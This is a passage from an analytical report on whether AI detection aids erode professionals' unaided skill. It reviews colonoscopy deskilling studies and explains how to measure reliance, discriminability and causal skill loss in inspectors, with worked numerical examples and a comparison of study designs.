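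Okumura and colleagues reply that these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so doctors were unlikely to miss them in either room, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are the more likely cause. They are probably right, but in defending the AI this way they concede that patients in the two kinds of room may have differed in ways the matching did not catch. This is a bigger problem for the comparison between rooms than for the trend in unaided detection, provided that the kind of patient sent to the unaided rooms stayed the same for three years.

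### Norway: giving the AI back

Pedersen and colleagues came closest to a direct test of lasting skill loss. Each doctor at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The six experienced doctors, who had each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after they stopped using it.

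For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Given a first-phase rate of 28.3%, the limits of that interval correspond to last-phase rates of about 23% and 31%. The trial found no significant loss, but its data are compatible with a loss of five percentage points, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. A loss of that size would mean that doctors found a polyp of this size in about 50 fewer patients per 1,000.

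Pedersen and colleagues planned for enough colonoscopies to detect a five-point improvement while the AI was on. They did not set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would still count as preserved skill. Their conclusion that they observed no deskilling is accurate, but a hospital could not use it as proof that its doctors won't lose a moderate amount of skill.

The Norwegian and Polish results also conflict less than they appear to. Their confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. If we treat the two measures as equivalent, the Norwegian odds ratio is 1.35 times the Polish one, with a confidence interval from about 0.98 to 1.86, so chance could just about explain the whole difference.

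The Norwegian figure of 0.93 is not adjusted for changes in the patients. In the last phase, a smaller share of the experienced doctors' patients were returning for a check after an earlier polyp or cancer (8.0%, down from 11.4%), and doctors find polyps in about half of such patients. Changes in the reasons for examination explain roughly half of the small fall from 28.3% to 27.2%.

Six doctors is a very small sample, and their individual results vary a lot: three doctors' rates fell and three rose. The largest fall was from 36.1% to 28.5%, and the largest rise was from 14.3% to 27.7%, for a doctor who did only 47 colonoscopies in the last phase. Either change could be due to chance. The largest fall has a margin of error of about eight points, even though that doctor did more than 200 colonoscopies in each phase.

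The seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, clearly benefited while using the AI. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, and was still 36.3% after they stopped using it. Most of this apparent lasting gain came from a change in which doctors did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 in the last phase, and the other four had started at 37.5% and finished at 38.8%. Pedersen and colleagues' model, which accounts for this change, gives an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

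All the doctors in the Norwegian trial went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary improvement could hide a loss of skill, as in the Japanese study. This is a smaller worry for the experienced group, who were further along in their careers and finished sooner. On average, their colonoscopies in the last phase took place about four months after their colonoscopies with AI.

A larger worry is that the experienced doctors may hardly have used the AI's help. Their detection rate did not rise when the AI was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to it. Some doctors found its sound signal especially disturbing. A doctor who ignores the AI's boxes and searches as before gets just as much practice, so there is no reason to expect a loss of skill. The trial studied six people who had access to AI, and its results may not reveal much about people who come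 to depend on it.

The Norwegian measure differs from an ADR. It counts any polyp that the doctor judges to be at least 5 mm across by comparing it with an instrument in the picture, and no pathologist has to confirm it. A doctor who began to give larger size estimates would therefore seem to have improved. However, the measure has the advantage of including serrated growths.

### Could all three be right?

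Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference between Norway and Poland. The Polish doctors did their unaided colonoscopies during a period when they were also using AI, while the Norwegian doctors did theirs after the AI had been switched off. Doctors could get into the habit of searching less carefully while they are using AI, then gradually lose that habit once it is switched off. In that case, the Norwegian results, which are averaged over a whole phase, could hide a dip in performance in the first few days. Mori co-authored both studies, so the differing results don't come from rival groups.

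If that explanation is right, the Polish doctors did not have a lasting loss of skill. Even if it is wrong, the Polish study could not have established deskilling, because it followed unaided detection for only three months and never tested whether the doctors recovered. A temporary decline would still have mattered to the patients examined during those months.

Timing does not explain the Japanese result, since those doctors were also moving between aided and unaided work. The amount of unaided practice does not explain it either, since about 47% of the later Polish colonoscopies were unaided, if the figure of 1,382 counts them all, and the Japanese centre had AI in half of its rooms. Something other than AI may have lowered the Polish rate, or three years of experience may have hidden a similar effect in Japan.

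The size of the growths may also explain why the Norwegian and Polish results differ. AI mainly helps doctors find small adenomas, so doctors might stop looking hard for small ones. If they became worse only at finding growths under 5 mm, the Polish detection rate would fall, but detection of advanced adenomas would not change and the Norwegian data would not show the loss. Small growths are also the least dangerous, so such a loss would harm patients less than a six-point drop suggests. An inspectorate might not be able to assume the same about small defects, because a small crack in a load-bearing weld can grow.

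Together, the studies make a short-term drop in unaided searching plausible, but they do not prove a lasting loss of ability. None of them comes close to ruling out a moderate loss.

### Beyond colonoscopy

There is even less evidence from other occupations. In the review that also covered the Swedish mammography trial, Sánchez searched four medical databases up to August 2026 and cites only the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence of lost unaided skill. His review does not rule out other evidence, because he selected studies by judgement and did not appraise the Japanese or Norwegian one. Neither the Swedish trial nor the baggage experiment with certified screeners has results on unaided skill after months of AI use.

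Another colonoscopy study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors whose initial training included AI had better quality measures in their later independent work than doctors who had trained conventionally. This is encouraging for trainees, but the study covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records. It also did not test whether established experts can lose a skill.

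These studies also used older AI. The Polish doctors used Olympus's ENDO-AID in 2021 and 2022, and the Norwegians used version 2 of Medtronic's GI Genius. Both are single-purpose detectors that mark locations, as most inspection tools do, so their age matters mainly because newer detectors may be more accurate. A more accurate tool gives people better reason to stop searching for themselves, so they might lose more skill than they did with these versions. It could also attract experts who, like some of the Norwegians, saw little point in the old one.

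The Polish situation closely resembles nuclear safeguards, where an inspector may be allowed to use a tool at one facility but not at the next. Whether the inspectorate benefits overall depends on how often its inspectors can use the tool. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If doctors gained those eight points with AI and lost six without it, they would need to use AI in at least 43% of colonoscopies to find adenomas in more patients overall.

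That threshold is only illustrative because it combines results from different countries and kinds of study. It could also be too low. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the trials' comparison groups may have searched less well after exposure to AI, which would exaggerate the eight-point gain. In a three-month trial of GI Genius at Zhou's hospital, the ADR was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it. If AI brings no gain, even a small loss of unaided skill would leave patients worse off.

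## What has to be measured to say that expertise is preserved?

The accuracy of an inspector working with an AI tool does not show whether the inspector is judging as well as they would alone. Suppose the two examine 1,000 items together, and the AI alone would get 950 right. The inspector corrects 10 of its 50 errors and wrongly overturns 5 of its correct outputs, so the team gets 955 right, slightly more than the AI alone. If the same inspector would have judged 40 of those 50 items correctly without the AI, they missed at least 30 errors that they would have caught alone.

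The team's score could also stay the same if the inspector's skill faded. A year later, the inspector might judge only 15 of the 50 items correctly alone, but if they still corrected 10 when working with the AI, the team would score 95.5% again. If the developer had improved the AI in the meantime, the score could have risen.

Experiments outside inspection show how much people's scores with AI can differ from their scores without it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while people alone answered slightly more than a third correctly. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people's performance with AI was higher than their later unaided performance by 0.22 correct placements per minute, or about 6%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from the randomised evidence that help reliably improves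 performance while people have it, but that its effects on what they can do alone range from clearly negative to clearly positive. Evaluators therefore can't infer the effect on unaided performance from the improvement with help.

An inspectorate needs at least two measurements to say that expertise is preserved. It needs to know how well inspectors perform without the AI, and how well they perform on items the AI gets wrong, both with the AI off and with it on.

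### Scoring reliance on the AI

Researchers have many ways to measure whether people rely on AI too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used such measures. The invented inspector can illustrate how the common ones change when skill fades. In this example, the inspector writes down an answer before seeing the AI's. These first answers are right on 760 of the 950 items that the AI gets right and on 40 of the 50 it gets wrong. The inspector always keeps an answer that matches the AI's. After the skill fades, the first answers are right on only 15 of those 50, and nothing else changes.

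| Measure | What it counts | At first | After skill fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Final answers that are right | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Switch fraction | Disagreements in which the inspector adopts the AI's answer | 93% | 93% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Disagreements that end in the right answer | 85% | 95% |
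| Over-reliance, simple version | Wrong AI outputs that the inspector accepts | 80% | 80% |
| Under-reliance, simple version | Correct AI outputs that the inspector rejects | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | The inspector's wrong first answers that they change to the AI's right one | 97% | 97% |
| Relative self-reliance | The inspector's right first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong | 25% | 67% |
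| Unaided score on AI-wrong items | First answers that are right when the AI is wrong | 80% | 30% |

Only the last row shows the loss. Two of the reliance measures improve, because an inspector with fewer correct judgements has fewer to abandon. Relative self-reliance is still worth keeping because it comes closest to measuring over-reliance, but it is safe to interpret only alongside the unaided score.

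The simple version of over-reliance counts all 40 accepted errors against the inspector, including 10 that they could not have caught alone. Ten of the 22 experiments used this version, ten compared the final answer with a first answer, and two used a scheme that labels every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), someone who starts out wrong and adopts the AI's right answer shows "appropriate reliance" under the simple version but "beneficial over-reliance" under the labelling scheme.

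Most of these measures need a recorded first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one. That suits an AI that gives a second opinion, but most inspection tools show their marks from the start. Making inspectors answer before they see the marks forces them to do a search they might otherwise skip, so the test would probably understate over-reliance in ordinary use. An alternative is to have inspectors examine one set of items with the AI off and an equally hard set with it running as usual. If they correctly judge 80% of the items the AI gets wrong when it is off, and 20% when it is on, the 60-point gap estimates over-reliance, although it does not identify the items on which it happened.

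Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition mixes up two failures. A person may follow the AI too often overall, or follow it on the wrong items. Their method separates the two, and works on the invented inspector like this:

- Following the AI every time would give 950 right answers. Picking the better answer in all 230 disagreements would give 990, so collaboration could add 40.
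- The inspector reached 955, which is 35 short of the best possible score.
- They followed the AI in 215 disagreements, although it was right in only 190. Someone who followed it 215 times but chose those occasions perfectly would have scored 965.
- Following the AI too often therefore cost 25 right answers, and following it on the wrong items cost another 10.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions, they found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would hardly have helped. The method's weakness is that it compares people with an ideal decision-maker who always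 knows which answer is better. Guo and colleagues accept that this standard is too high, and they also calculate a lower one.

Combined scores can mislead in the same way as team accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the software presented the advice. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so the explanations showed no sign of helping them catch errors. An inspectorate should report correct and incorrect overriding separately. The invented inspector correctly overrode 10 of 50 wrong outputs (20%) and incorrectly overrode 5 of 950 right ones (0.5%).

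People can reject a wrong output and still not find the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61% of participants adopted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong, and those who rejected it were right only 29% of the time. An inspector might likewise dismiss a false mark on a weld and still miss the crack beside it. Tests should therefore require inspectors to point to the target, so that a lucky "yes" doesn't count as a hit.

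When the answer is a quantity, such as the length of a crack, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the AI's. An inspector who first estimates 4 mm, sees the AI's 8 mm and settles on 7 mm has moved three-quarters of the way. This measure is informative only if the tester knows the true length.

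### Less able, or more reluctant to flag?

An inspector's hit rate can fall for two quite different reasons. They may have become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or they may want more evidence before they flag anything. Signal detection theory separates these. It assumes that each item gives the inspector some amount of evidence for a target, that items with a target give more on average, and that the inspector flags an item when the evidence passes a threshold. Two formulas follow, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-positive rate:

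d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from targets and from harmless items, and is zero for someone who guesses. The decision criterion, c, is zero when the inspector has no bias toward either answer, and rises as they become more reluctant to flag an item.

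Suppose an inspector's unaided hit rate falls from 80% to 65% after a year with AI, while their false-positive rate falls from 10% to 4%.

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| After | 0.39 | −1.75 | 2.14 | 0.68 |

Under this model, the inspector still tells targets from harmless items as well as before, but has become much more reluctant to flag them. Someone who reported only the hit rate would mistake this reluctance for a loss of discriminability.

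The missed targets still matter. If 20 of 1,000 containers have a broken seal, the inspector now misses seven instead of four, but raises 39 false alarms instead of 98. That might be a good trade in a factory with a cheap later check, but a terrible one where each miss could be an undetected diversion of nuclear material. An inspectorate should therefore set a minimum hit rate as well as a minimum d′.

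Reluctance to flag bags is easier to treat than lost ability. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) asked 31 certified airport screeners to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Twenty-one of them became readier to flag bags, and their hit rate for familiar weapons rose from 79% to 90% within the same session. Their false-positive rate also rose, from 9% to 25%, and the time they took to clear a harmless bag rose from about 7 seconds to over 11. The other ten barely changed, so an instruction will not work on everyone.

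AI can also lower the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 members of the public to judge whether a theme was present in word puzzles. AI recommendations lowered c by 0.19, or by 0.34 with explanations, without significantly changing accuracy or d′. People who knew more about the task shifted as much as others, from which Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible. However, they tested no professionals, and each person did only 20 puzzles.

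A shift in the decision criterion, c, while the AI is on is not necessarily a fault. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best way to use an imperfect alarm is to apply two criteria, a lower one for items the system flags and a higher one for the rest. Testers should therefore calculate c separately for flagged and unflagged items. But an inspector who keeps the higher criterion after the AI is switched off misses more targets.

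**When d′ hides a loss.** The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies as much among targets as among harmless items. In baggage screening it seems to vary more among targets, perhaps because some weapons are obvious and others are nearly invisible. Sterchi and colleagues noticed the consequence when their screeners became readier to flag. For familiar weapons, d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, although the screeners had no reason to have become less able and looked at the targets about as often as before. A different measure stayed constant:

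dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here, s is the spread of the evidence among harmless items divided by the spread among targets. When s is 1, dₐ equals d′. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, s was about 0.5.

With s at 0.5, the invented inspector's discriminability drops from 1.88 to 1.59. The same hit and false-positive rates that seemed to show only a shift in criterion now indicate a loss of ability. A study that relied on d′ alone could miss deskilling when inspectors had also become more cautious about flagging. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating both versions. An inspectorate should claim that discriminability is preserved only if both versions support the claim, or it should ask inspectors to rate their confidence in each answer and use the ratings to estimate s.

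They also found that A′, a measure that airports have used to certify screeners, fails in the same way as d′.

A smaller problem is that d′ cannot be calculated when an inspector flags no harmless items, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common fix, which replaces a rate of zero with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. With 20 harmless items the rate becomes 2.5%, and with 100 it becomes 0.5%. This difference alone adds 0.6 to d′, so the tests before and after AI should be the same length.

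### Confidence, search and reasons

These measures help to explain why a score changed, and may give an earlier warning than the score itself.

Inspectors need to know when their own judgement is good enough to overrule the AI. The quickest check, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses, is to ask people how many items they got right and subtract the actual number. An inspector who guesses 90 out of 100 but got 80 right is overconfident by 10. However, someone could guess the total correctly and still be sure of their wrong answers and doubtful of their right ones. Confidence ratings for each item avoid this problem, since about 90% of the answers an inspector rates as 90% certain should be right if the inspector judges their own accuracy well.

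Testers should collect these ratings with the AI off. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied people playing board games and found that those who felt least successful with an AI assistant did best after it was removed.

Search behaviour shows whether an inspector missed a target because they never looked at it or because they looked and dismissed it. The simplest measures are the time spent on each image and the share of the image examined. Software can record that share if inspectors have to uncover the image with a mouse. Eye tracking is more precise but not infallible. Sterchi and colleagues recorded a gaze on the target in about 71% of images with familiar weapons, yet screeners found about 79% of those weapons, so they evidently spotted some without a recorded look. Experts are often quick, so shorter searches are not necessarily bad, but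 they are worrying if the hit rate also falls or if searches are shorter only for images that the AI left unmarked.

Inspectors' written reasons can show when a correct answer rests only on the AI's mark. "Linear shadow at the weld toe, too straight for a surface scratch" shows that the inspector considered an alternative, while anyone could write "indication present". Two experienced colleagues could score each reason on whether the inspector names the evidence, rules out a harmless explanation and identifies a further check that would settle the matter. The scorers should not know whether the inspector wrote the reason before or after the AI was introduced.

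The evidence that such scores would track skill is only indirect. In the board-game study, people who more often put their own reasoning into words while using the assistant did better afterwards without it. The link remained after the researchers controlled for earlier skill, but they acknowledge that they measured that skill weakly, and people who like to think aloud may differ in other ways. Writing also slows the work and may itself improve it, so testers should ask for reasons on only a sample of items, after the inspector has decided. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a conceptual paper on doctors, Greengrass (2026) adds that people will hide their doubts if they expect a record of their reasoning to count against them. This is a good argument for keeping explanations written for training separate from formal assessments.

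### Building the test

All of these measures depend on the test items, and the first requirement is to know the correct answer to each. The answers must come from something other than people or software reading the same image. For example, a laboratory can cut a weld open after radiographing it, and testers can open and reclose some of the seals themselves. If senior inspectors vote on each image instead, a weld with a crack they all overlook is recorded as sound, and a colleague who finds the crack is marked wrong. If they vote with the AI on, its misses can be recorded as correct answers, and the test no longer counts those items as AI errors.

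The test items should be about as hard as those inspectors see at work, and hard enough that a loss of skill would lower scores. Sterchi and colleagues used software to merge guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items into X-ray images of passenger bags. Each item appeared once in an easy view and once rotated. If the screeners had found every item, the test could not have detected a modest loss of skill.

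Half of the weapons in their first experiment came from the airport's own training system, and half were new to the screeners. In normal conditions, the screeners found 79% of the familiar weapons but only 58% of the novel ones. A test of only familiar targets would therefore have overstated their skill. It could also miss a decline that shows only on novel targets. Inspectorates need some targets that are new to the inspector and some that are new to the tool. In verification, they could ask colleagues to design concealments that both might miss. Each round of testing needs new targets, because inspectors may recognize those they have already seen.

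The timing of the test also matters. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a paper on how people judge factual claims, defines its outcome as how well people judge new topics without the assistant, months after practice. It describes a month-long study in which conversations with an AI improved people's judgements at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the AI may not have caused the fall, but a test of claims people had already discussed would have missed it.

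**The test needs enough items that the AI gets wrong.** A tool that errs on 5% of items will make only about five errors in a test of 100, which is far too few to score. The best way to find more is to run the tool on a whole archive of items with known answers. Testers can keep the items it gets wrong, along with its output, because the next version of the software may get them right. These items are likely to be hard for people too, so a fair test of over-reliance compares inspectors' scores on them with the AI on and off, rather than comparing them with scores on items the AI gets right.

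Testers can also plant errors, but the score then depends on how large those errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had put errors into some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They also wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. An inspectorate that planted only large errors would get a reassuring score that was a poor guide to how well its inspectors catch the tool's real errors.

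A test with the AI on can also include only a limited number of AI errors. Inspectors who see the tool fail on every third item will stop trusting it and behave quite differently from colleagues who see it fail once a day. A test with the AI off can include any number of items that the AI gets wrong, because inspectors don't see its output.

Inspectors may remember a striking image for months, so the tests before and after AI is introduced need two forms, with different items of equal difficulty. Sterchi and colleagues divided their images into blocks with the same number of weapons of each type, familiarity and view, and varied the order of the blocks between screeners. An inspectorate should also try its forms on inspectors outside the study, since two forms can contain the same mix of items and still differ in difficulty. If form B is five points harder and everyone takes it second, the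 drop in scores will look like deskilling. Giving half of the inspectors form B first prevents this.

In both baggage experiments, half of the images contained a prohibited item. This keeps the test short, since at a prevalence of one in a thousand it would need 50,000 images to include 50 targets. But people are more willing to flag an image when targets are common, which raises both hits and false positives. Such a test therefore cannot show how much evidence inspectors need before they flag an image at work when targets are rare.

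Keeping prevalence, and what inspectors are told about it, the same in every round at least makes the rounds comparable. Adding a long block with very few targets would bring the test closer to the job, but inspectors would still know they were being tested. Seeding test items into live work avoids that problem. It is harder to decide how many items and inspectors any of these tests needs before a stable score is evidence that expertise is preserved.

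## Which comparisons can show that the tool caused a change in skill?

Suppose an inspector scores 80% on an unaided test, works with an AI tool for a year and then scores 74%. The drop may be due to the tool, a harder test or a heavier workload. Researchers need to know what the same inspector would have scored after a year without the tool. They can't observe that score, so they have to estimate it from other people's scores or from scores at other times.

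Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the relevant comparisons when people use an algorithm repeatedly. These depend on whether someone has used the AI before and whether it is on today. This invented example gives hit rates for the same inspectors on the same date, at equal false-positive rates.

| | AI off today | AI on today |
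|---|---|---|
| Never used the AI before | 80% | 88% |
| Used the AI for a year | 74% | 86% |

Wang and Baiocchi name four effects, each of which is a difference between two of these scores:

- The immediate effect is what the AI adds the first time someone uses it (88 − 80 = +8 points).
- The habituation effect is what a year of use does to performance with the AI on (86 − 88 = −2).
- The global effect compares always having the AI with never having it (86 − 80 = +6).
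- The skilling effect is what a year of use does to performance with the AI off (74 − 80 = −6).

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. It does not include the skilling effect, so a trial can measure a tool's benefit accurately and still provide no information about deskilling. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

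The table below shows who works with the AI, and when, in the main designs.

| Design | Who uses the AI when | What it can show about skill | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Everyone: off, then on | Whether unaided scores changed | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Before, during and after | Everyone: off, on, off | Whether scores recover once the AI is gone | Steady improvement or decline over time |
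| Crossover | Half: on, then off. Half: off, then on | Little, unless everyone also takes unaided tests | The first period affects the second |
| Case by case | Everyone: on for some items, off for others | Almost nothing | The same exposed people do both |
| Random assignment of people | Half: on for months. Half: off for months | The effect of past use on unaided skill | Dropouts, and AI use in the "off" group |
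| Staggered introduction | Each site: off, then on from a random date | The effect of use so far, if sites keep testing unaided | No unexposed site is left at the end |

### Following the same people over time

A before-and-after study treats the whole drop from 80% last year to 74% this year as an effect of the AI. The Polish colonoscopy study has this weakness, and Sánchez names seasonal variation among the other possible explanations for its result.

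Another figure from that study makes these explanations harder to dismiss. After the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with its help, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That rate is higher than their 22.4% without the AI in the same months, but lower than their 28.4% before it was introduced. The doctors may have lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it, or something else that winter may have lowered detection with and without the AI. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is also small enough to be chance.

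An inspectorate can improve on this design cheaply. Several unaided tests in the year before the tool arrives would show whether scores were already falling, and tests at a site without the tool would show whether scores fell there too.

Removing the AI after a period of use gives a second change to observe. If inspectors' unaided scores fall after the tool is introduced and recover after it is removed, a steady trend can't explain both the fall and the recovery. This design is least convincing for a lasting loss of skill, the outcome an inspectorate fears most, because scores would not recover.

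In the Norwegian trial, which used this design, Pedersen and colleagues included the time since each doctor's first colonoscopy in the study among the variables they tested, and found no significant effect of time. The experienced doctors' colonoscopies took place on average 2.2 months into the study in the phase before AI, 7.6 months in the phase with it, and 11.8 months in the phase after its removal. Because time increased with each phase, a statistical model can't easily separate their effects, so the result is only weak evidence that time made no difference.

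### Why the ordinary crossover fails

In a crossover trial, each person receives both treatments in random order. This works well for painkillers because each patient serves as their own comparison and the first drug leaves the body before the second period begins. Carry-over is any effect that lasts into the next period, and researchers leave a gap between periods, called the washout, to get rid of it.

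An ordinary crossover therefore assumes that the first period doesn't affect scores in the second, but deskilling is exactly such an effect. In the invented example, inspectors who start with the AI score 86% with it and then 74% without it. Those who start unaided score 80% and then 88% with the AI. In the usual analysis, researchers average the two aided scores (87%) and the two unaided scores (77%), and conclude that the AI adds ten points. This is neither the immediate effect nor the global effect, and the averaging hides the six-point drop in unaided skill, from 80% to 74%. A longer washout doesn't help, because one long enough to remove the effect of the first period would remove the deskilling that the researchers want to measure.

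Researchers who test how well doctors read images with AI already treat any lasting effect of the AI on the doctors as a source of bias. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five doctors read 82 radiographs unaided, then read them again with AI four weeks later. The unaided reading came first to avoid bias from exposure to the AI, and the gap was meant to stop the doctors from remembering the images. *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* used a six-week gap for the same reason, and its four readers had never used AI in routine reporting. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists, also new to the AI, did 100 unaided readings before they received any information about it.

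Putting the unaided session first makes sense for measuring immediate help. But nobody in these studies read unaided after using the AI, so the studies can't show any change in skill. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* mixed the order for three radiologists and 50 images. However, it did so over only several days, which is too short for lasting skill loss.

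A crossover trial can still be useful if researchers analyse the first period separately. *Colonoscopy Training With or Without Artificial Intelligence Among Endoscopy Residents* is a registered University of Thessaly trial that was due to start in February 2026. Ten trainees are to train with or without AI and then cross over. The main outcome is the adenoma miss rate, measured at the end of the first year and again after the crossover. At the first measurement, each trainee will have had only one kind of training, so comparing the groups could reveal a failure to acquire skill if everyone is tested without AI. The second measurement is harder to interpret because both groups will have used AI by then. With only five people in each group, one gifted trainee could determine the result.

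### Assigning cases instead of people

Many trials randomly assign each patient or item to be examined with or without the AI. This gives two well-matched sets of cases and is a good way to measure how much the AI helps the people in the trial at that moment. But the same people examine both sets. If working with the AI has made them worse at searching alone, their unaided results already reflect that decline, and the trial has no unaffected people to compare them with.

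In the invented example, such a trial would measure a 12-point difference between 86% and 74%, twice the benefit of introducing the tool. The measured benefit would grow as the inspectors got worse at working without the AI.

The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi work out what happens if unaided skill stays the same but people gradually become more inclined to follow the AI. In a long trial, the error in the estimated benefit approaches

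−(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β*

where *p* is the share of cases with AI, *μ* is the share of its outputs that are right, and *β* is how much constant use raises the chance that someone goes along with it. With AI on half of the cases, 90% accuracy and a *β* of 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by eight percentage points. People who see the AI on only half of their cases don't come to rely on it as much as people who always have it, and relying on an accurate AI usually pays. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) likewise treats decision-makers' biases as something that the experiment's design can induce. The habits an inspector forms in a trial may therefore differ from those they would form in service.

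Researchers can check whether earlier cases affect later ones, but the check is weak. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) examined 1,891 decisions by a judge who received an algorithm's risk score in some cases and not in others. The judge's decisions did not depend significantly on how many cases on the previous hearing date had come with a score. This may rule out a large effect from one hearing date to the next, but it can't rule out a slow change over months, because the judge was working with the scores throughout.

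### Were the control groups in earlier trials weakened?

Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author, thinks this problem may have affected earlier colonoscopy trials. He suggests in The ASCO Post that constant exposure to AI may already have made the doctors in those trials worse, so their unaided colonoscopies may not have been like ordinary ones. If doctors in the 44 pooled trials had all lost six points, as the Polish doctors seemed to, the AI's eight-point advantage would shrink to two.

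The comparison that worries Mori is common. For example, according to the ISRCTN registry, the aim of COLO-DETECT, a trial of GI Genius, is to find out whether colonoscopists detect more polyps with the tool than without it.

Zhou objects that the suggestion is hard to support without checking each trial's design, including whether the doctors who did the unaided colonoscopies had been exposed to AI. The objection is fair, because a control group of doctors who had never used AI could not have lost skill by using it. In a short trial, exposure may also have been too brief to affect their skill.

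Researchers could settle much of this from the trials' own records by sorting the unaided colonoscopies by how many AI-assisted ones the doctor had already done. If Mori is right, the detection rate in the control group should start close to the doctor's rate before the trial and fall as that number rises.

Trials that assign whole hospitals to AI or no AI also help, provided that doctors at the control hospitals don't use it elsewhere. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a large trial that randomised groups rather than individual patients, in which AI still improved adenoma detection. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* also reports a benefit at facilities with AI compared with control facilities. These results make it unlikely that weakened controls explain the entire benefit, but they don't show how much the other trials exaggerated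 it.

### Assigning people to months with or without AI

To measure the skilling effect, researchers should randomly assign inspectors to work with or without the AI. All the inspectors take an unaided test, half then use the AI for several months while the others work as before, and all take another unaided test. The estimated effect is the change in the AI users' score minus the change in the other group's score. If AI users fall from 80% to 75% while the others rise from 80% to 82% because they have become used to the test, the estimated loss is seven points, compared with five if researchers had tested only the AI users before and after.

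*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a short experiment of this kind. In August 2026, participants practised fraction arithmetic with no AI, with an AI assistant, or with the assistant plus feedback, a reward or both, and then all answered six problems alone. The researchers registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan beforehand so that they could not choose the most striking result afterwards. An inspectorate that wants to test whether established skill declines has to run the comparison for as long as a decline might take to develop.

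The researchers also told participants in advance that the final test would measure what they could do alone. An inspectorate has to decide whether to do the same. Inspectors who expect an unaided test may keep in practice, so the result of an announced test would apply only to services that also announce such tests.

The analysis should compare inspectors by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if some of them hardly used the tool. Inspectors who choose to use it a lot may differ from the rest, just as the people who asked for help in the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues may have differed from those who didn't.

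Colleagues in different groups can spoil the comparison by working together. Wang and Baiocchi point out that doctors may influence one another's opinion of an algorithm, and recommend assigning whole sites to one group when this is likely. Two inspectors who travel together should at least be in the same group, because otherwise the one without the AI will see its marks on the other's screen.

### Crossing past use with present use

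If inspectors take the final test both with the AI off and with it on, the results can fill all four cells of the first table. The difference between the groups with the AI off measures the lasting change in skill. The difference between "on" and "off" scores among people who had never used the tool measures the immediate help. Inspectors should do the unaided part first, so that the group without AI still hasn't used the tool when its unaided skill is measured.

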